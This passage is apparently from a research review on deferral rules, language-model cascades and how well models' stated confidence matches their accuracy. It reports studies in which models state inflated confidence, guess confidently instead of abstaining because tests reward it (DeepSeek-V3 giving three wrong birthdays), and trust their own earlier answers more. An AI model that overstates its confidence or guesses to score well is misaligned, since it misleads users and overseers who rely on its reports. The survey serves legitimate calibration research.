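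*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the invalid estimates to the symmetry of the earlier loss, which treats the deferral output just like the class outputs, rather than to the softmax. It proposes an asymmetric softmax loss that is consistent and keeps the estimates within bounds.

### Deferring to real people

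Most of these experiments used simulated experts, partly because few datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, with and without help from an AI system. Across 14 possible findings, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%.

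Ordinary deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. Adding the option of deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to radiologists.

A deferral rule given only the finding in question did as well as any rule also given the image. The gain therefore seems to come from learning which reader is best for each kind of finding. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into a single average reader, because different radiologists had read different images. A hospital would defer to one radiologist, whose strengths may differ from the average reader's.

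They repeated the test with a simulated AI on two larger datasets, where ordinary deferral did help, raising accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0% on one of them. The simulated AI's error rate was designed to depend on the finding, which gave the deferral rule a pattern that may have been clearer than any in the real readings.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a more favourable example, the staging of liver scarring from CT scans. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

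Even an accurate record of an expert's past decisions can mislead, because deferral changes which cases the expert sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured this change on chest X-rays in *Too Much of the Same*. The rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, and three deferral methods set to defer 10% of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, and in the other two groups one kind made up 90% of the images. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the other two. People classified a kind less accurately when it was the more common one. For example, they classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced group, but 62% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth.

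Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times in a row. Their analysis supports this only tentatively, and trained radiologists may behave differently from online volunteers. But an estimate of q = 0.75 from a balanced sample would be 10 percentage points too high for the unbalanced set. A system that relied on it would defer to people with a 0.65 chance of being right when the model had a 0.70 chance.

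An expert's accuracy can also change over time through fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the deferral rule a recent history of the expert's results, so that the estimate of q can fall when those results get worse. The method requires knowing soon after each decision whether the expert was right, which a radiology department may not learn for months.

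### Cascades of language models

The other decision-maker can be a larger model. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a larger, more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold. The larger model's price is the fee in the deferral rule.

Many designers can't train a language model and a deferral rule together, because they have access only to the finished model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) therefore studies two-stage deferral, which leaves the models fixed and trains only the rule that decides where to send each input.

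A rule that defers to a larger model whenever a smaller model's confidence falls below a threshold ignores the larger model's chance of being right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, found that such a rule often works very well anyway, but that learned deferral rules did significantly better when the later models were good at only some inputs, when the labels were noisy, and when new cases differed from the training data.

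Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how much a confidence score helps. It compares escalating the least confident answers with escalating the same share at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over all possible shares. For two models, that gain is

G(cheap model) − G(larger model), where G = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC − ½).

Both AUROCs use the smaller model's confidence score. The first measures how well that score ranks the smaller model's answers, and the second measures how well it ranks the larger model's answers to the same questions.

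Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the larger one 85%, and the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for the cheap model. If the score is unrelated to the larger model's mistakes, the average gain is 0.21 × 0.30, or 6.3 percentage points. If the score predicts the larger model's mistakes equally well, the gain falls to 6.3 − 3.8 = 2.5 points. A low score then often means the question is hard for both models, so escalating it costs money without producing a right answer.

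Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models on five benchmarks, with nine scores. The best pairs of models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the other 17.

Two of the scores came from a regression that predicts the difference between the two models' correctness, which is close to what the ideal rule compares. For scores based on a numerical summary of the question and answer, predicting this difference worked better than predicting the cheap model's correctness on four of the five benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised the gain over a single model from 4.7 points to 7.3. But simple scores based on the probabilities the cheap model gave the words in its answer did about as well or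 better on several benchmarks, so the extra modelling wasn't always worthwhile.

Some newer methods try to make the smaller model's uncertainty more trustworthy. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence score with a set of candidate answers, using labelled questions to calibrate the set's size so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the larger model. This gives a guarantee for the answers the system accepts, but the size of the set still does not directly indicate whether the larger model would do better.

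*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method that lets a language model hand over a task partway through when its word probabilities suggest that it will fail. According to the paper's analysis, the benefit of handing over depends on a calibrated estimate of the chance that the model will eventually succeed.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses a small model's stated confidence to decide which of 2,100 scoring decisions in educational assessment to escalate to a large model. It tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and picks the cheapest one that keeps chance-corrected agreement within 0.02 of the large model's. Because the search uses labelled cases, the stated confidences only have to rank the decisions well. For one of the three pairs of models, no threshold met that limit, because the stated confidences of the small model, Gemini Lite, fell in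 too narrow a range.

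## How well language models' stated confidence matches their error rates

A digit classifier chooses among ten answers and computes a number for each. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens it writes is the probability of that exact wording. Chow's rule instead needs the probability that the answer is right, and many wordings can give the same answer.

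Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.35, "It is Canberra" with 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.20. The total probability that it answers Canberra is 0.80, but no single wording has more than 0.35. Adding up the wordings is easy here, but a paragraph-long answer has far too many to list. Long answers also tend to get low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and twenty have 0.12.

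Even the total of 0.80 is only the probability that the model writes some version of "Canberra". As with a softmax output, we have to measure whether answers with that probability are right 80% of the time.

### Four substitutes for the posterior

To get a confidence score from token probabilities on a multiple-choice question, a tester can give the model the question and options, read the probability of each option's letter as the next token, and divide each probability by their sum. If A has 0.60, the other letters have 0.20 together and unrelated tokens have the remaining 0.20, the score for A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For free text, the tester multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, makes answers of different lengths comparable. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer and a twenty-token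 answer both score 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that even with multiple choice, the score depends on decisions such as which tokens count as the answer.

Token probabilities are less informative when a model writes out its reasoning first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that reasoning that names an answer option biases the probability of the final answer letter. The letter will almost certainly match the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. They also could not get usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

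Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used a different probability in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model proposes an answer, and the tester asks it whether that answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True", called P(True). This question reduces any free-text answer to a choice between two words, so the number of possible wordings no longer matters. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks with a single question and answer.

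Agreement among samples, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used with Gemini Pro, requires only the model's text. The tester can group the sampled answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the score. If seven of ten answers say Canberra, the score is 0.7. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses ten samples and a majority vote as one of its baselines. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and the score measures consistency, so a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in all ten answers and score 1.0.

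Stated confidence is the easiest of the four to obtain. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) end each multiple-choice question by asking the model for a whole number from 0 to 100, and they explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The model returns its answer and the number together. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it is sensitive to how the request is phrased.

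These scores can respond differently to the same conversation. In the dialogues that *Not One Belief* studied, P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer, and barely changed when the user asked again or agreed. Stated confidence changed mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it changed with the number of turns rather than the evidence.

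Early work on stated confidence gave some hopeful results. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that GPT-3 could express calibrated uncertainty after being fine-tuned to do so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that it tended to improve in more capable models.

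### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions after publishing their analysis plan. The models' stated confidence in their chosen answers averaged 88%, but they answered only 79% of the questions correctly.

This average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

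The puzzles and the trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the team built another test, LifeEval, that asks only one kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and predicts the person's age at death. It also states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The team compared each stated probability with the actual probability from US life tables. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

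With errors like these, the average gap depends on the mix of questions. On a test with 32% one-year questions and 68% twenty-year questions, average stated confidence and average accuracy would both be 66%. The test would appear to show no overconfidence, although the stated figures would be about 25 points too high on the one-year questions and 11 points too low on the twenty-year questions. An equal mix would show overconfidence of 6 to 7 points.

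Underconfidence and overconfidence can both lead to wrong decisions under Chow's rule. At d = 0.1, a system that uses the stated confidence of 80.5% rejects predictions that have a 92% chance of being right. At d = 0.7, a system that uses the stated confidence of 34.2% accepts predictions that have a 9.6% chance of being right.

LifeEval also produced one of the most favourable results for stated confidence. Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

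| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible predictions would have had an average probability of 56.8%, so both groups predicted lifespans almost as well as possible. They differed in how closely their confidence followed the difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this as a slope, the rate at which a model's overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. The slope is about 1 for a model that always states the same confidence and 0 for one whose confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

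LifeEval may be unusually favorable to stated confidence, though. Each question gives the allowed margin of error, which indicates its difficulty, since predicting to within 1 year is harder than predicting to within 20. Trivia questions don't include a clue like this. The life tables may also have been in the model's training data.

Calibration errors are much larger on tests made up mostly of hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI uses each model's stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error. Because the gap in each confidence bin is squared before averaging, large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists errors of 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (45.9% of questions right), 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 (34.4%) and 83 points for Llama 4 Maverick (5.7%).

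Some of that error may come from mistakes in the answer key. The same article reports an estimate by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If a model confidently gives the right answer and the key is wrong, the test counts that answer as a confident error.

*MSQA* (2026) found large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy on factual questions from many languages and cultures. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The best-calibrated model, GPT-5.2, had an ECE of 34.1 points, an average gap of about a third of the scale, though the paper calls this reasonable calibration.

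### Brier scores on ConfidenceBench

The ConfidenceBench results are more favourable to recent models. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private so models could not train on them. Fifty concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. Another 50 are about specific words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last 50 are effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

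Fifteen models answered every question three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table includes the volunteer, three of the better-scoring models and the five worst. The last column gives the Brier score each would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Answerer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
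| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
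| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. That person's expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and the last five models in the table did worse.

This baseline is strict because random guesses on these questions are wrong three times out of four, which makes their outcomes fairly predictable. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better than they would have by always stating their own accuracy (last column), so their stated confidence contained some useful information. By the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,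 one of the newest models in the test, much worse.

Claude Opus 4.6, at the top of the table, had a Brier score 43% lower than its constant would get, and it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5 only up to the standard setting. Its score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one. The score at the high setting was 0.121, but the difference between the standard and high settings was well within the variation between runs.

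The choice of questions probably helps the stronger models. Nearly all of them did well on the calculations, and a model can often recognise an unknowable question from its wording. It can therefore score well by stating high confidence on the calculations and 25% on the unknowable questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 8.6 points on ConfidenceBench but 39.1 points on *MSQA*, where an unfamiliar question may look much like a familiar one.

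Refusals may also have improved some Brier scores, where lower is better. The team counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875 on average, while a wrong answer with 80% confidence scores 0.64. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions. Across all models, most refusals were on the book questions, often on copyright grounds.

### Forecasting success on open conjectures

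Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for forecasts on much harder problems. In August 2026, the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The team required a proof or counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

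They then excluded eight conjectures resolved before the forecasts, three without a clear true-or-false statement, and two whose wording let the model answer an easier question than intended. The average forecast for the remaining 87 was 0.617, and the model resolved 9 of them, a fraction of 0.103.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
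| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and stating the actual success rate would have scored 0.092.

The forecasts were better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. Choosing 17 at random would have yielded about 1.8 successes on average. But the AUROC is uncertain because it depends on only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, and the real uncertainty is larger because some of the successes used closely related arguments.

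The 51-point gap does not measure how far off the model's forecasts are for conjectures left out of the list. Suppose that every conjecture in the field had a 10% chance and the model's forecasts scattered around 10%. The average forecast would be right, but every forecast above 50% would be far too high, and a list of only those would look like this one. The high forecasts on the list are still miscalibrated, because calibrated forecasts of 60% come true 60% of the time however the list was chosen.

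These forecasts were also made before any work on the problem, with no fixed limit on effort. Confidence in a finished answer could be more accurate. For 75 of the original 100 conjectures, the final records contain only claims of partial progress.

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the probabilities that Microsoft-Decision-1 gave its chosen answers were also useful for ranking (AUROC 0.811) but poorly calibrated (ECE 0.331).

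### The same model on different tasks

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models searched the folder with software tools, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. In a separate quiz, most of the same models read values from pictures of charts, giving 102 scored answers per model.

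The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated confidence varied least, with Claude Fable 5, whose confidence best separated right from wrong answers.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: stated | Fable 5: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts | 97.9 | 97.1% | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5 | 82.9% | 91.8 | 89.4% |
| Full folder | 97.7 | 78.9% | 88.2 | 80.5% |

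GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98 on every task. This was almost exactly right on the charts but 16 to 19 points too high on the documents. Fable 5 was underconfident by about 8 points on the charts and overconfident by 2 to 8 points on the documents. A tester who used only the chart quiz would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was better calibrated than Fable 5.

The difference would matter to a system that rejects answers below a confidence threshold. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, so a threshold of 90 would have rejected none of its 21 errors. The same threshold would have rejected 26 of Fable 5's answers, including 8 of its 13 errors. Fable 5's stated confidence was still unreliable between 80 and 89, where only 13 of its 20 answers were right.

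Sánchez warns that the automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 answers, about 3% of the total, from wrong to right across the six models, so the reported overconfidence is probably somewhat too high. Correcting the marking is unlikely to eliminate GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence, since about 19 of its 21 errors with the relevant documents would have to be marking mistakes.

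Stated confidence did much worse at separating right from wrong answers in a study where the questions were deliberately misleading. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was casual and about hockey tickets. The confidence and accuracy figures below come from sessions that gave no information about the source of the texts, while the correlations also include sessions with added context or instructions.

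| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Correlation of confidence with being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.015 |

Higher confidence was associated with correct answers for only one of the six models, Fable 5, and the correlation was weak. For three of the other five, higher confidence was associated with wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, a large improvement on GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from two years earlier. But Sol's confidence did not help identify which matches were wrong, so rejecting matches below a confidence threshold would have been no better than rejecting them at random.

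The study ran 1,081 sessions, but all used the same three texts. If a model is especially confident about one text and usually assigns it to the wrong writer, that text alone can make the model's correlation negative. Lee presents the work as a case study, and we can't estimate from it how often stated confidence fails in this way on ordinary questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that one correction per model would not be enough. Recalibrating the model on the document questions would lower a stated confidence of 98 to about 82, but would leave it underconfident by 15 points on the charts. On the conjectures, the Ultra version's forecasts were 51 points too high on average.

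### What developers report

None of these studies gives calibration results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than the models they tested. The rheumatology study tested two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, and reports that they often state round confidence figures that fall exactly on the boundary between two bins. Their measured ECE can therefore depend on which bin the tester puts those figures in.

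Developers seldom report calibration for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine included results from dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration, and showed how it changed after training with human feedback.

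*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the report treats calibration as part of honesty. It describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. To set a threshold, a designer would also need to know how often the model is wrong at each level of stated confidence.

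## Why stated confidence departs from the chance of being right

The errors in stated confidence go in both directions and vary from task to task, so a single cause is unlikely to explain them all. Three of the proposed causes have direct experimental support. Reward models, which score responses during training, tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. Chat models state more confidence in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own. The result of a calibration test also depends on how the tester reads the scores. A fourth proposal, that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer, has supporting evidence but also a rival explanation. The roles of test marking and noise are still conjecture.

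### Rewards that ignore the stated number

Developers train many reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, using reinforcement learning to make well-rewarded responses more likely. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, the standard reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected reward is

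p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The stated confidence c does not appear. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 whether it states 60% or 99%. (Some newer rewards include a scoring rule, which brings c back in.)

GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to each question and weights each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a right response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If six of eight responses are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whatever confidence it states.

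This reward can leave an inaccurate stated confidence uncorrected, but it doesn't directly encourage a higher one. A slight added preference for assured answers would be enough to produce overconfidence. If that preference adds 0.1c to the reward, the expected reward becomes p + 0.1c, which is highest at c = 1 for every p, so even a model with a 5% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 100%.

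Human preferences are a plausible source of such a bonus. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as early evidence that training with human feedback makes models overconfident. In this training, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

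Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical responses with different confidence scores attached. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other had a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the dataset marked the response as the worse of its original pair.

They then fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Training Llama3-8B with this reward model instead of the ordinary one reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on grade-school maths by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A control model that was trained to state its confidence, but with the ordinary reward model, was less well calibrated. The corrected reward therefore seems to have improved calibration, at least in the two small models they trained.

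### Reward and token probabilities

Reinforcement learning can also distort token probabilities, by a different route. Suppose that, given everything a model can tell about a question, answer A has a 0.7 chance of being right and B has 0.3. A model that learns to predict the right answers in such cases does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. A model that earns 1 for each right answer and writes A with probability π has an expected reward of

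0.7π + 0.3(1 − π),

which is highest at π = 1. The model learns to write A every time, so its token probability is 1 for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on Qwen3-4B. They trained copies of the model on the same data using supervised fine-tuning (which teaches a model to reproduce example answers), GRPO, or DPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse responses). The table gives averages over seven tasks. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, a version of P(True) that uses "Yes" and "No".

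| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning did much better than GRPO and DPO. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but in their results both methods reduced ECE. They attribute the reduction to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence stays the same. That could explain most of the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but less of the change under DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that has never had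 it.

The experiment does show that changing a threshold has little effect when most probabilities are extreme. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which it looked up documents from 25% to only 31%, because few of its probabilities were between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

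The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects stated confidence is mixed. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on written reasoning can both improve the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks. This fits the LifeEval results, where the reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others. But the reasoning models in *Thinking Out Loud* answered "I don't know" significantly less often on factual questions.

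In contrast, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in a model's stated confidence after GRPO. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that AUROC got steadily worse during GRPO as accuracy improved. Both kinds of result are possible when the reward ignores the stated number, because the number can change as a side effect of whatever else the model learns.

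Stated confidence can also be poor before any of this training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. It measured the models' confidence in all four options for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. The table averages the results over the six models.

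| Confidence measure | ECE, base models | ECE, instruction-tuned chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

A model that states the same percentage for every option has an ECE equal to the distance between that percentage and 25%, because one option in four is right. The base models' stated percentages were therefore about as far off as always stating 64%, and the tuned models' about as far off as always stating 86%. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of both token probabilities and stated percentages, but base models with well-calibrated token probabilities already stated poorly calibrated percentages.

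### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes a related problem, confident false statements, partly to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because wrong answers lose no points, Chow's threshold is 0 and a model should never abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests scored this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

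Kalai and colleagues compare a model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain with an otherwise similar model that always guesses. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and the second model's guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time. On the usual score, which counts only correct answers, the first model gets 60 and the second gets 64, so a developer who chooses by that score will pick the one that guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first would still score 60, but the second would score 60 + 4 − 36 = 28.

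Kalai and colleagues also give an example of such guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

This argument explains why a model answers, but not why it states high confidence when it does. The guessing model in the example could state 10% for each of its 40 guesses and still score 64, because the test doesn't mark the stated number. Perhaps training for these tests also teaches a model to sound sure, and this habit carries over when a user asks for a percentage. Testing that idea would require training the same model under two marking schemes and comparing the percentages it states.

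Some evidence also suggests that marking is not the main cause. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, although its developer presumably also wants it to do well on the usual tests.

Kalai and colleagues argue separately that models make errors even before such tests influence them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Their bound allows an exception for badly calibrated models, since a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. A model that is often wrong could therefore still be well calibrated.

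### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed models a question with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose when the answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, averaged over the six instruction-tuned models on MMLU.

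| Confidence measure | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 26% is for the verbal scale, whose seven levels the team converted to numbers from 0 to 1. For stated percentages, the effect on ECE ranged from 2.0 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 34.7 points in Qwen3 30B. It was 8.7 points in GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested.

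Because the answers were identical, the experiment is good evidence that their place in the conversation affects confidence, but weaker evidence that moving them to the user's turn helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. The team asked about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong, so lowering confidence in everything reduces ECE. For both measures of stated confidence, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did. A model that lowered its stated confidence in every option from 80% to 60% would reduce its ECE from 0.55 to 0.35 but still not distinguish right options from wrong ones.

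The models also remained overconfident. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn.

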